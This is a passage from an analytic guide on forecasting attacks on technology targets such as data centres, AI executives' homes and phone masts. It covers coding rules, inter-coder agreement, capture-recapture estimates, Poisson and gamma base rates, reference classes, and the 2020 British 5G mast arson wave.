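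Two days after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, a 25-year-old and a 23-year-old, whom police later caught, allegedly shot at the house from a car. Fortune (2026) reports that it was unclear whether they had targeted Altman, but calls the two incidents the most visible attacks on the head of an AI company to date. A count of attacks on AI executives for that week is therefore one or two, depending on whether it includes the shooting.

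Coders should record the motive for the shots as "unknown" until evidence emerges about the two suspects' reasons, even though the timing suggests a copycat attack. If coders treat closeness in time to an earlier attack as evidence of motive, their data will show that attacks come in clusters, and anyone who uses those data to measure imitation will find a pattern that the coders' own assumption produced.

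Motives often remain unknown even in attacks on people, which police investigate thoroughly. Zoschak and Keneally could not identify a clear motive in 32 of their 74 incidents, because some attackers left too little evidence and others left evidence of a jumble of beliefs.

### Five incidents and a trend

The political dispute over the CSIS brief concerned a small number of incidents. The brief appeared in September 2025, shortly after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. CSIS had counted five left-wing attacks and plots in the United States between 1 January and 4 July, compared with one from the right. It reported that left-wing attacks outnumbered far-right attacks for the first time in more than 30 years, and that 2025 was on course to be the left's most violent year in that period. Left-wing incidents had averaged 0.6 a year from 1994 to 2000 and 4.0 a year from 2016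 to 2024.

Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, wrote that the brief had "fatal analytic flaws" and fed false narratives. They objected mainly that five incidents could not support a claim about a trend. Cooter told Michigan Public that almost any increase in left-wing violence would look like a big jump because the historical level was so low. She also worried that people were already treating the finding as a projection for the rest of 2025 and beyond.

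Other critics disputed individual cases. Jacob Ware of the Council on Foreign Relations said he might have counted the fires at Tesla sites, which CSIS left out, and would not necessarily have counted the burning of 11 New York police cars, which CSIS included. The Washington Examiner's *Study showing increase in left-wing violence omitted numerous acts of left-wing violence* criticized CSIS's handling of three attacks connected with Israel and Gaza. Despite the headline, CSIS had included those attacks but classified them as ethnonationalist.

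Daniel Byman, who wrote the brief with Riley McCabe, replied that different coding would change the numbers but not the general trends. He also said that the fall in right-wing attacks was "actually much more striking" than the rise on the left, and a rough calculation supports him. If left-wing incidents happened independently at a steady rate of four a year, about 5 per cent of half-years would have five or more. Excluding the police cars leaves four incidents, and about 14 per cent of half-years would have at least that many. Right-wing incidents had averaged 20 a year since 2011, and at that rate only about one half-year in 2,000 would have no more than one. Real attacks cluster, so these odds are too extreme, but the gap between them is very large. The data are good evidence that right-wing attacks fell but only weak evidence that left-wing attacks rose.

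Byman's claim about coding is harder to accept. He excluded the Tesla attacks because nobody seemed to have intended to kill, but CSIS counted the police cars, a late-night arson at a Republican Party office in New Mexico, and six firebombings of anti-abortion offices and pregnancy centres in 2022, which it describes as attacks on unoccupied buildings. Adding the more than 20 Tesla incidents between January and April 2025 would raise the count from five to at least 25, which would strengthen the claim of a rise.

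The same change would also raise the counts for earlier years. The averages in the brief imply only about 17 left-wing incidents between 1994 and 2010, although CSIS includes environmental and animal-rights violence in the category. The FBI counted more than 40 criminal acts by the Earth Liberation Front alone, mostly in those years, so CSIS must have left out a large part of the Front's campaign. In 2020, CSIS counted 222 left-wing attacks and plots since 1994, but the figures in its 2025 brief imply well under 100. If the older arsons were included, 2025 might no longer be a record. A forecaster can use a narrow or broad definition but has to apply it to every year.

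ISD's review provides limited independent confirmation. It lists seven incidents associated with left-wing causes in 2025 and two in 2024, but two of the seven concerned the war between Israel and Hamas, which CSIS puts in another category, and another was the killing of Kirk, which came after the CSIS data ended. Zoschak and Keneally also warn that in January 2025 they improved their system for finding incidents, which may account for some of the rise in their overall total, although they tightened their definitions at the same time.

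HSToday's *The Left-Wing Threat* concludes that five incidents can carry some analytic weight and that the question is how much. For technology targets, five incidents carry almost no weight because the count depends so heavily on the rule for which incidents to include. Depending on that rule, the same country had either more than 20 attacks on Tesla in the first half of 2025 or none.

Michigan Public converts the 144 right-wing incidents between 1994 and 2000 into a rate of 12 every six months. Those dates span seven years, so the rate should be about ten.

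### A procedure for building a count

A forecaster who builds a new list should write down the definition, the area and the dates before looking for cases. The first search should combine words for targets ("data centre", "substation", "phone mast", "fibre cable", company names) with words for acts ("arson", "shots", "explosion", "sabotage"), but not words for motives. A search for "anti-AI attack" in June 2026 would not have found the Mesa explosion. The search should use terms in each country's own language, such as *Brandanschlag* in German. A second search can start from court documents and claims of responsibility and work back to the incidents.

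The forecaster needs a rule for what counts as one incident, since a case like Bourges can count once or three times. Any sensible rule will do if the forecaster applies it throughout. Keeping the rejected cases, with the reason for each rejection, lets someone with a different definition restore them. The forecaster should repeat the searches after six months, since charges and communiqués often come late.

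Two people should then code every report without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they read 40 reports and decide whether each describes a politically motivated attack on a technology target. Both say yes to 12 and no to 20. They split on the other eight, with each coder saying yes to four. They agree on 80 per cent, which sounds good. But each of them said yes 40 per cent of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 52 per cent of reports (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

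kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

The two coders have achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. That is low enough that they should find the clause of the definition they disagree about, rewrite it and start again. A third person can settle the disputes that remain.

Each case also needs a grade for the evidence of motive. *AI Hacking Incidents* offers a good model, although its subject is different. It grades the evidence that attackers used AI as confirmed, strong or suspected, and of its 289 cases up to 17 November 2026, 146 are in the top grade. For attacks on technology, the codes could be:

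- Stated: the attacker gives an anti-technology reason in a credible claim, a message at the scene or other writing, or prosecutors allege one in a charging document.
- Inferred: there is no such statement, but other evidence about the attacker, such as earlier posts, points to that reason.
- Unknown: the evidence is missing or contradictory, or consists only of the target and the timing.
- Other: the evidence points to a different reason, such as profit or anger at an owner's politics.

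The grade describes the evidence for a motive, not a suspect's guilt. It lets the forecaster give a range instead of hiding a judgement in a single total. For American attacks on AI executives and on officials who approve data centres, the low count for April 2026 is two, covering the Indianapolis attack and the firebombing, which both had stated motives. The high count is three, which adds the shots fired from the car.

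### Estimating how many attacks the list has missed

*AI Hacking Incidents* warns that its figures show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". Comparing two lists of incidents to see how much they overlap gives a rough estimate of how many went unrecorded. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

Suppose that one researcher searches news reports and finds 24 attacks, while another works from court records and claims of responsibility and finds 15. Nine attacks are on both lists, so together they have found 30. The news search caught nine of the 15 attacks on the second list, or 60 per cent. If it catches 60 per cent of all attacks, then its 24 cases imply a total of 40:

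estimated total = (24 × 15) / 9 = 40

About ten attacks are therefore missing from both lists. A version of the formula that corrects for small numbers gives a total of 39, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 30 to 50. If the researchers miss a single match, such as a fire dated 6 April on one list and 7 April on the other, the overlap drops to eight and the estimated total rises to 45.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an attack more likely to be on the other, but in practice it usually does. Reporters and prosecutors are both likely to notice a large fire, and both may miss a small one whose perpetrators stay silent. This makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low, so it is best to treat 40 as a minimum. The error would be larger if both lists were compiled from the same newspapers.

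Both lists must also use the same definition. For France and Germany in 2025, Lubrano's cases and Europol's left-wing attacks do not overlap, because Europol lists no left-wing attacks there, and the formula would require dividing by zero. The two sources count different things, so their lack of overlap cannot show how many attacks both missed.

### Known cases and the 2027 question

The table below applies the criteria of the 2027 question, except its dates, to known cases. It includes foreign cases to show what a broader question would count. It excludes military strikes, which are now numerous enough in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine that Hall (2026), in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, describes a new front in war. Attacks on Flock cameras and driverless taxis would need separate counts.

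| Date | Case | US data centre or its supply? | Fire, shots or explosion? | Anti-technology motive | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Plot against an Amazon data centre | Yes | No, foiled | Other | No |
| January–April 2025 | More than 20 attacks on Tesla in the US | No | In some cases | Other | No |
| February 2025 | Alleged threat to burn an xAI site in Tennessee | Probably | No, threat only | Other | No |
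| November 2025 | Fire at Meudon | No, France | Yes | Stated | No |
| January 2026 | Power cables in Berlin | No, Germany | Yes | Stated | No |
| February 2026 | Substation in Nevada | No known link | No, a vehicle | Unknown | No |
| 6 April 2026 | Councillor's house, Indianapolis | No, a home | Yes | Stated | No |
| 7 April 2026 | Fires in Pisa and near Bourges | No, Italy and France | Yes | Stated | No |
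| 10 April 2026 | Firebomb at Altman's home | No, a home | Yes | Stated | No |
| 12 April 2026 | Alleged shots at Altman's home | No, a home | Yes | Unknown | No |
| 21 June 2026 | Substation in Mesa | Yes, supply | Yes | Unknown | Not so far |
| July 2026 | Copper theft in Virginia | Yes | No | Other | No |
| 15 September 2026 | Windows at Mila, Montreal | No, Canada | No | Stated | No |
| September–October 2026 | Starlink sites in three EU countries | No | Yes | Unknown | No |

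No American case meets every condition, although the Mesa case lacks only a known motive, which evidence at the trial could still establish. If cases outside the United States were included, Meudon would count. Berlin would also count if one of the 2,000 businesses that lost power was a data centre, since the Vulkangruppe named AI's demand for electricity among its reasons.

The count for the exact question is therefore zero, or one if Mesa qualifies. The overlap method cannot correct a count of zero, because two empty lists have no cases to compare. A forecaster can apply it to a broader class, such as all arson and shooting at American technology targets, and assume that the lists miss the same share of data centre attacks. That assumption probably overstates the share missed for large fires at working data centres, which reporters would be unlikely to miss, and understates it for a few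 shots at a fence or a small fire on a building site.

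## Turning counts into a base rate

The Poisson model is the usual way to turn a count of attacks into a probability. It assumes that attacks happen independently and at a constant average rate, written λ (lambda) and measured here in attacks per year.

Suppose the rate is 0.5 a year. The chance of an attack on any one day is then about 0.5/365, and a year without attacks requires 365 quiet days in a row. The chance of that is (1 − 0.5/365)^365, or 0.61. Cutting the year into ever shorter slices brings the answer ever closer to exp(−0.5), which is also 0.61. Over t years the chance of no attack is exp(−λt), so:

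chance of at least one attack = 1 − exp(−λt)

At an average of 0.5 attacks a year, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 39 per cent. It is less than 50 per cent because some years would have two or more attacks, which leaves more years with none.

### The Vulkangruppe: 13 attacks in 15 years

The Vulkangruppe is a good case to start with because somebody has counted its attacks. Lubrano credits the network with at least 13 since 2011. In January 2026 the German government gave members of parliament a list of 13 with their dates, which the Deutscher Bundestag (2026) published. The first is from 23 May 2011 and the last from 3 January 2026, all in Berlin or the surrounding state of Brandenburg. Taking the period as 15 years:

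λ = 13 / 15 = 0.87 attacks a year

1 − exp(−0.87) = 0.58

The model gives a 58 per cent chance of at least one attack in a year. The chance of exactly one is 36 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 22 per cent. The chance of at least one is 35 per cent over six months and 82 per cent over two years.

The dates of the attacks provide a rough check on the model. Ten of the 15 calendar years from 2011 to 2025 had at least one attack, and the model, fitted to the 12 attacks in those years, predicts about eight. The attacks were spread slightly more evenly than chance would usually produce, but not by enough to reject the model. They also did not clearly become more frequent. Five occurred from 2011 to 2017 and seven from 2018 to 2025. With a constant rate, at least seven of the 12 would fall in the later period 48 per cent of the time.

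The period starts with an attack and ends with the one that prompted the parliamentary questions, which makes the rate look too high. Counting the 12 gaps between attacks over 14.6 years avoids this and lowers the yearly chance of at least one attack to 56 per cent. The government counts a set of coordinated fires on the railways in October 2011 as one event. That suits the Poisson model, which assumes events are independent, because fires that one group sets in one operation are not.

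It is also unclear whether one group carried out all 13 attacks. In their questions in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Anschlag auf die Stromversorgung in Berlin* (2026), members point out that another group using the name condemned the January 2026 attack. Without that attack, the yearly chance would be 55 per cent. The count may also be one too low. The government dates the spring 2025 attack to 29 April, but a question in the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Linksextremer Brandanschlag der „Vulkangruppe“ in Berlin-Dahlem* (2025) concerns a radio mast fire that a witness reported on 1 May. These are probably the same attack, but if they were separate, the yearly chance would be 61 per cent.

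The small size of the count matters more than any of these corrections. A group with a true rate of 0.46 attacks a year would carry out 13 or more in 15 years about one time in 40, and a group with a rate of 1.48 would carry out 13 or fewer about as rarely. Those two rates are the ends of the 95 per cent interval, and they correspond to chances of 37 and 77 per cent of at least one attack in a year. That range is a better summary of the record than the single figure of 58 per cent.

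This range covers only attacks under one name in one region. The government's list leaves out the anarchist attack on the power supply of the Adlershof technology park in September 2025. The Counter Extremism Project's *Europe’s Violent Extreme Left* notes that sabotage of German infrastructure extends beyond the Vulkangruppe name. Three months before Adlershof, Berlin's government had rated the risk of further left-wing extremist attacks on energy and communications sites as "high". The rating was right, but a forecaster who looked only at the Vulkangruppe's record would have scored Adlershof as a miss.

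### When the count is zero or one

The 2027 question covers fires, shootings and explosions at American data centres. The count since the start of 2021 is zero, or one if the Mesa substation case turns out to qualify. Even if the true rate were one attack every ten years, there would be a 55 per cent chance of seeing none in six years, so the forecast cannot simply be the 0 per cent that comes from dividing zero by six.

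The standard remedy is to start with a range of plausible rates and let the data narrow it. Statisticians usually describe the starting range with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers with two settings, a and b. One can read these as the memory of having already seen a attacks in b years. After n more attacks in T more years, the updated curve is a gamma distribution with settings a + n and b + T. Averaging the Poisson formula over all the rates on the updated curve gives:

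chance of at least one attack in the next t years = 1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + n)

A common choice when little is known is the Jeffreys prior, which sets a to 0.5 and b to 0. For the 2027 question, with T = 6 and t = 1:

- No attacks: 1 − (6/7)^0.5 = 7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the rate corresponds to yearly chances from almost nothing to 34 per cent.
- One attack, if Mesa counts: 1 − (6/7)^1.5 = 21 per cent, with an interval from 2 to 54 per cent.

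Counting a single doubtful case triples the forecast. With so little data, the choice of prior also matters. Setting a to 1 is as defensible as setting it to 0.5, but it doubles the forecast for no attacks from 7 to 14 per cent. For the Vulkangruppe, the Jeffreys prior gives 58 per cent, the same as the simple formula, because adding half an attack to a count of 13 makes little difference.

Forecasters can choose any prior they like, but a forecast of zero is also an assumption, and it amounts to complete certainty that the first attack will never come. With a prior, other people can at least see the assumption and replace it.

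### More data centres, more chances

A count per year treats 2021 and 2027 as equal, although there will be many more data centres to attack in 2027. Dividing by exposure corrects for this. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States had 3,000 data centres in 2021 and added 500 a year. By the end of 2026 the sites would have accumulated 25,500 site-years:

3,000 + 3,500 + 4,000 + 4,500 + 5,000 + 5,500 = 25,500

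The past six years contain 25,500 site-years, which equal 4.25 years at the 6,000 sites there would be in 2027. Using 4.25 instead of six in the gamma formula raises the forecast from 7 to 10 per cent without Mesa, and from 21 to 27 per cent with it. The yearly risk to a single site is much lower, at about one in 25,000, based on one attack in 25,500 site-years.

Buildings may be the wrong thing to count, since the 2027 question includes building sites and people tend to fight over data centres before anyone builds them. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports that local opponents blocked or delayed 75 American projects in the first quarter of 2026, as many as in the whole of 2025, and that the number of opposition groups doubled to 833. If the risk of violence grew in step with such disputes, it would have risen much faster than the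 number of buildings. But this opposition is lawful, nobody has shown that attacks grow in proportion to it, and a blocked project removes a target. The figures are a reason to give recent years more weight than 2021, but they are not enough to determine how much more.

Dividing by exposure also spreads the risk evenly over all sites, which is certainly wrong. Pakalapati and Davis (2025), in *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States*, mapped incidents that ACLED recorded between 2020 and 2024, mostly demonstrations that turned violent. About one county in eight had any incidents. Those counties averaged 4.6 each, but Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland, had 167. If those counties had all faced the same constant risk, the standard deviation of their counts would have been about 2, but it was 12.

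Differences in risk between places do not harm a national forecast, because independent Poisson processes with different rates add up to another Poisson process. They do matter a great deal to anyone insuring a particular site. The national forecast suffers when one attack sets off others, or when the same news prompts several attacks. Pakalapati and Davis think this is common, and the model does not account for it.

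### Did 2026 really exceed earlier years?

A constant rate is a poor assumption if the rate has just jumped. We can test for a jump by first assuming that the rate never changed. Each attack was then equally likely to fall on any day, so the chance that it fell in a given period depends only on the period's length.

Comparing counts from two periods of equal length is like tossing a coin for each incident. Zoschak and Keneally counted two left-wing incidents in 2024 and seven in 2025. If the rate was the same in both years, each of the nine incidents had an even chance of falling in 2025. Nine tosses of a fair coin give seven or more heads 9 per cent of the time, so the rise could easily be luck. Three of the seven were attacks or plots against immigration enforcement and may have had a common trigger. If so, the incidents were not independent, and the probability of a rise this large by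 chance is higher than 9 per cent.

The same test can compare 2026, up to 5 December, with the five years before it. The period from 1 January to 5 December makes up 15.7 per cent of the whole, so at a constant rate each attack had a 15.7 per cent chance of falling in it. The result depends on which attacks one includes:

| Attacks counted in Europe and North America | 2021–2025 | 2026 | Chance of at least this many in 2026 at a constant rate |
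|---|---|---|---|
| Fires and shootings in the incident table with a stated anti-technology motive | 1 | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, plus other infrastructure sabotage that Lubrano or the German government lists | 9 | 6 | 2% |
| The same, plus anarchist attacks on Tesla in Europe, one per city | 15 | 6 | 10% |

The incident table was made to test the wording of the 2027 question and drew mainly on recent cases, which makes 2026 look extraordinary. It omits the Grenoble sabotage of 2022, four Vulkangruppe attacks, the sabotage of French railways before the 2024 Olympics, and the attacks at Cannes and Adlershof. Adding these and the sabotage of Italian railways during the 2026 Winter Olympics changes the odds from one in 2,000 to one in 50. Also adding the attacks on Tesla in Frankfurt in 2023 and in five other European cities in 2025 changes the odds to one in ten.

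Even these wider counts probably miss more of the earlier attacks than of the recent ones. An article from GNET (2026) describes the attack on Sam Altman's home as a step in a "quiet escalation" and notes that most such attacks go unnoticed. If so, the true total for 2021–2025 is higher than 15, and 2026 stands out even less. The events of April also prompted people to ask whether 2026 was exceptional, and tests prompted by alarming numbers come out "significant" too often.

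Still, 2026 was probably worse than the years before it. In the widest count, attacks rose from three a year in 2021–2025 to a yearly rate of 6.5 in 2026, about double. The change looks sharper for attacks on people. Two American attacks on AI executives or officials who back data centres had a stated motive in 2026, compared with none in the previous five years. If the rate had been constant, the chance of both falling in 2026 would be only one in 40. But the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* rightly warns that two incidents do not establish a unified movement.

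The incidents that two reports cite as signs of a growing threat do not show that attacks are increasing. ACLED's *United States and Canada Overview* (2026) says the Indianapolis shooting represents "an immediate and growing risk around data centers". The risk may well be growing, but one shooting cannot show that. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) reports a "spike in incidents" and gives three examples: activists who threw balloons filled with chemicals at a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, the Michigan treasurer who resigned after death threats, and an alleged plot, motivated partly by data centres' use of water, to kill officials at a White House event. None of the three would count towards the 2027 question, and such events could become more common without a rise in attacks.

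### Choosing a reference class

So far the forecast for 2027 has used only attacks on technology. There are so few of these that a forecaster might instead use a rate from a larger set of cases. The table gives the rates for several sets and the number of attacks American data centres would have suffered at each rate in 2021–2026, when the actual number was zero or one.

| Reference class | Count | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Expected in six years |
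|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that meet the 2027 criteria | 0 in 6 years | 0.08 | 7% | – |
| The same, with Mesa | 1 in 6 years | 0.25 | 21% | – |
| Vulkangruppe attacks | 13 in 15 years | 0.87 | 58% | 5 |
| US environmental and animal-rights crimes, 1970–2007 | 1,069 in 38 years | 28 | Over 99% | 169 |
| Bombings and arsons against abortion providers, 1977–2022 | About 240 in 46 years | 5.2 | Over 99% | 31 |
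| Politically motivated attacks on US chief executives, 2021–2026 | 2 in 6 years | 0.42 | 32% | – |

The rates in the rows with two or fewer attacks include the Jeffreys prior.

Counting only attacks on technology matches the question exactly and avoids having to argue that a laboratory or a clinic resembles a data centre, but there are almost no such attacks. Including Europe adds Meudon and the Vulkangruppe, but also adds an anarchist scene with decades of practice in sabotage. No American group is known to have a comparable record against data centres, so using the Vulkangruppe's 58 per cent would assume that one exists or soon will.

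The figure of 1,069 criminal incidents by environmental and animal-rights radicals comes from *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups in the United States* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012). The analogy has much in its favour, because these radicals lived in the same country, attacked property more than people, often used fire and chose firms whose work they thought was destroying nature. Many opponents of data centres also object to the centres' use of water and power.

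But the incidents include much minor crime that the 2027 question would exclude. HSToday's tally for the Animal and Earth Liberation Fronts alone gives about six attacks a year, less than a quarter of the rate. The Fronts also had a shared name, shared rules and sympathisers who publicised their claims, while opposition to data centres so far consists mainly of residents who attend planning meetings. The Fronts had many kinds of target, from fur farms to car dealerships, whereas the question concerns one kind of building.

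**Violence against abortion providers.** The National Abortion Federation, which represents providers, has recorded about 240 bombings and arsons since 1977. This is in one respect the closest analogy, because clinics, like data centres, are fixed sites that provoke local opposition, from both a large lawful movement and a small violent fringe. Many of the attackers acted alone, as the suspects in the April 2026 American cases allegedly did.

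The main objection to comparing data centres with abortion clinics is that opponents of abortion believe they are preventing the killing of children, which is a far stronger motive for violence than higher electricity bills. Only a minority of those who object to data centres believe that AI will kill everyone. Clinics must also admit the public, while data centres have no reason to. The record since 2021 confirms that the two differ. At even a tenth of the clinics' rate, American data centres would have had about three attacks in six years, and the chance of seeing none would be about 4 per cent.

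**Attacks on business executives.** The two cases since 2021 are the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024 and the firebombing of Altman's home. The political motive in both is an allegation. This class suits a separate question about attacks on people, particularly as Lubrano thinks the earlier case influenced the man accused of the later one. It is nearly useless for the 2027 question, because attacks on homes do not count and an attacker who wants to kill a famous person has little reason to go to a data centre. The count also depends on what "executive" means. If it included founders, investors and regional managers, there would be more cases and many more people at risk.

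An even broader class would be all American terrorism. The CSIS dataset contains 750 attacks and plots over 31 and a half years, or about 24 a year. If the 2021 plot against an Amazon data centre was the only one with such a target, the rate for data centres is 0.03 a year, and the forecast is 3 per cent. That forecast rests on one foiled plot, despite the size of the dataset. The data also end before the events that made people worry about data centres.

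The attack rates for the movements against abortion and environmental destruction are better evidence of what could happen than of what usually happens, because both come from conflicts that had already produced people willing to commit arson year after year. If opposition to data centres produced such a group, and it matched the Fronts' rate of about six attacks a year, with half leaving the required evidence of motive, the chance of at least one qualifying attack in 2027 would be 95 per cent. The chance that such a group will form cannot be estimated from these analogies, since they include only causes that turned violent. Many other causes, including most local campaigns against unpopular buildings, never produced a campaign of arson, and nobody has counted them.

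### A base rate for the 2027 question

The attacks on technology alone should therefore supply the base rate, with the other classes as a reason not to set it too low. Two choices remain, namely whether Mesa counts and how far back to look. The years before 2025 add useful quiet time to the record, but there was much less hostility to data centres then. Using only 2025 and 2026 gives higher forecasts:

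| Period | Mesa does not count | Mesa counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2026 | 7% | 21% |
| 2025–2026 | 18% | 46% |

The base rate for at least one qualifying attack in 2027 thus lies between about 7 and 46 per cent. A single figure depends on how likely the Mesa case is to qualify. People attack substations for many reasons, so one chance in three seems generous enough. With that weight, the six-year record gives 12 per cent and the two-year record 27 per cent, with a midpoint of about 20 per cent. This estimate doesn't need a separate correction for new data centres, because giving the last two years extra weight already allows for some of that growth.

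Whether to count Mesa affects the forecast more than any other choice in this table, by 14 points in the longer period and 28 in the shorter. Evidence at the trial in March 2027 could therefore change the base rate more than any refinement of the formula. The choice of reference class matters even more, since it can move the forecast from 3 per cent to near certainty. A one-in-ten chance that a group as active as the Fronts will be attacking American data centres in 2027 would raise the forecast from 20 to about 27 per cent, and an even chance would raise it to 57 per cent.

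## Waves, copycats and long gaps

Attacks often come in bursts with long gaps between them, but the calculations so far have mostly assumed that they happen independently and at a steady rate. Arsonists burned dozens of British phone masts within a few weeks in 2020, while Theodore Kaczynski once went more than six years between bombs. A forecaster who assumes a steady rate will underestimate the risk during a burst, and may wrongly conclude from a long gap that a campaign is over.

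### The British mast fires

Fear of phone masts is older than 5G. Full Fact's *Here’s where those 5G and coronavirus conspiracy theories came from* (2020) traces it to protests against 3G masts and wifi in the early 2000s, which sometimes included vandalism. In 2018 a man in Gateshead climbed a lamp post to remove what he thought was a 5G antenna. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan, people who already thought 5G was harmful were ready to blame 5G for it.

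Accounts differ by up to two days on when 5G was first linked to the virus. *Burning Cell Towers, Out of Baseless Fear They Spread the Virus* (Satariano and Alba, 2020) cites a tweet of 19 January 2020. *‘Corona? 5G? or both?’* (Bruns, Harrington and Hurcombe, 2020) cites a French blog post of 20 January that circulated on Facebook. *COVID-19 and 5G conspiracy theories* (Langguth, Filkuková and colleagues, 2022) dates the first tweets to 21 January. Several people probably arrived at the claim separately.

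The claim that 5G was linked to the coronavirus stayed obscure for weeks. In the rest of January, Langguth and colleagues found 698 tweets that mentioned both 5G and the virus, but their software classified only 23 as promoting a link. Facebook posts on the two subjects rose from fewer than 30 a day to between 80 and 220 a day in February. Bruns and colleagues connect the rise with the British government's decision in late January to let the Chinese company Huawei help build the country's 5G network. When Britain went into lockdown on 23 March, telecom engineers kept working, and some people took this as proof that the government was installing 5G in secret.

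On 28 March a man who said he had run a large business unit at the mobile operator Vodafone posted a YouTube video blaming 5G for Covid-19. The Guardian later identified him as a pastor who had worked in sales at Vodafone for less than a year. YouTube deleted the video on 2 April. That day, fires damaged a mast in Birmingham and telecom equipment in Belfast, and the next evening two more fires followed in Liverpool within about an hour. By 10 April, according to Satariano and Alba, Britain had seen more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism that month, and people were sharing and celebrating videos of burning equipment on Facebook.

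The daily rate of fires seems to have peaked within days of the first ones. Mobile UK, the operators' trade association, said the rate was lower over Easter, from 10 to 13 April, than on the previous weekend, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. Langguth and colleagues count at least ten attacks in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands on the weekend before Easter, and more than 20 at Easter. The two accounts may be compatible. Operators reported 20 suspected arsons over the four days of Easter weekend, which is five a day, and press reports probably missed some of the earliest fires.

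The running totals roughly show the decline. The technology site Trusted Reviews reports 59 attacks by 21 April. The Guardian Nigeria's *The 5G coronavirus conspiracy theory takes a dark turn*, which relays figures from WIRED UK, reports 77 arsons between 30 March and early May. The Canary's *Around 90 mast attacks recorded during coronavirus lockdown* (2020) reports 87 by 26 May, and Langguth and colleagues report 121 by 2 July.

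| Period in 2020 | Total at the end | New attacks | Days | Attacks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March–21 April | 59 | 59 | 23 | 2.6 |
| 22 April–5 May | 77 | 18 | 14 | 1.3 |
| 6–26 May | 87 | 10 | 21 | 0.5 |
| 27 May–2 July | 121 | 34 | 37 | 0.9 |

Until late May the rate halved about every two weeks. The apparent rise in June may not be real, because the totals do not all cover the same kinds of attack. The figure of 59 covers attacks on telecom infrastructure, while 77 and 87 are arsons. Mobile UK also warned that reports from the late May bank holiday might arrive late, in which case some of May's fires would be counted in June. And the 121 may include kinds of attack that the earlier totals left out.

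WIRED UK counted 16 arson or sabotage attacks from 20 April to 5 May, or one a day. Including failed and attempted attacks raises its count to 74, or nearly five a day, which would hide the decline. The larger number is hard to believe because the same data list only 13 other sabotage incidents, including failed arsons, since 30 March. A Mobile UK spokesman also told Sbeglia Nin that daily attacks were "very low now" (*5G, COVID conspiracy theory claims 77 UK phone masts*).

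Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, later published two totals that appear to conflict. Ofcom's *Connected Nations 2020* (2020) reports attacks on 159 base stations from February to July 2020, with the loss of about 170,000 hours of service. Another Ofcom dataset has only 149 attacks over a longer period, from April to 11 November. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2023) explains that the two figures come from different data, and that the regulator cannot confirm their accuracy or speculate about motives. Forecasters therefore cannot subtract one total from the other to find the number of attacks in the autumn.

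The count in the Global Terrorism Database is lower still. *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020* found 105 arson attacks on "5G" masts worldwide in the database, fewer than the total for Britain alone by July. The attacks injured one person and killed nobody. The gap is a reason for caution when using the database to study small acts of sabotage, even in a year when the press was looking for them.

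Most of the masts did not carry 5G. Vodafone told Trusted Reviews that attackers had hit 24 of its masts, five of which had 5G, and EE reported a "very low" number among its 26 completed and attempted attacks. The arsonists either could not tell which masts had 5G or did not care. Measuring exposure by counting Britain's 5G sites, of which there were about 3,000 by the end of the year, would have left out most of the masts that burned.

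The lack of 5G also raises a question about motive. Langguth and colleagues admit that nobody knows who set most of the fires or why, so they infer the motive from the timing and from people who cited 5G when they harassed engineers. The inference is reasonable for the wave as a whole, since so many fires in so few weeks need some common explanation. It is much weaker for any single fire, which a bored teenager who had seen the news could have set. Many people similarly assumed that the man who set off a bomb near an AT&T building in Nashville on Christmas Day 2020 was targeting 5G, but Loadenthal (2021), in *Anti-5G, Infrastructure Sabotage, and COVID-19*, calls his exact motives unclear.

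### Fires in other countries

The Netherlands had four incidents in the week before Easter, and arsonists left an anti-5G slogan at one of them. Two masts burned in Ireland on Easter Sunday, and four burned in Quebec in the first five days of May. In June, people in Peru held eight technicians captive out of fear of 5G. Cyprus had four attacks in early July. Masts burned in South Africa in January 2021, nine months after the British peak.

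The list that Langguth and colleagues compiled includes a suspected arson in New Zealand on 27 March, six days before the fires in Birmingham and Belfast, so the idea may not have spread outward from Britain as this sequence suggests. German arsonists had attacked telecom equipment several times between 2013 and 2019. Loadenthal cites reports of more than 140 arsons in ten European countries, and writes that anarchists claimed most of the recent Western European attacks he lists, for reasons such as opposition to capitalism. His evidence includes claims of responsibility, so it probably under-represents arsonists who stayed silent. Still, some of the fires abroad would have happened without the virus, and a count of "5G attacks" in Europe combines at least two campaigns.

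### How a self-exciting process works

A self-exciting process is a statistical model in which each event raises the chance of more events for a while. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks. The rate of attacks at time t is:

λ(t) = μ + Σ (n/τ) × exp(−(t − tᵢ)/τ)

The sum runs over all the attacks that have already happened, at times t₁, t₂ and so on. The formula has three settings:

- μ (mu) is the background rate of attacks that would happen anyway.
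- n is the branching ratio, the average number of further attacks that each attack directly triggers.
- τ (tau) is the decay time. After τ days, the effect of an attack has fallen to 37 per cent of its initial strength.

If n is two-thirds and τ is seven days, an attack at first adds 0.095 attacks a day to the rate, falling to 0.035 after a week and 0.013 after two weeks. Over all future days, this adds up to two-thirds of an attack. The triggered attacks trigger others, so the expected number of further attacks is 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + ... = 2. Each independent attack therefore produces a family of three on average, including itself. In general, the average family size is 1/(1 − n). If n reaches one, the sum has no limit, and the wave grows until something outside the model stops it, such as arrests or a loss of interest.

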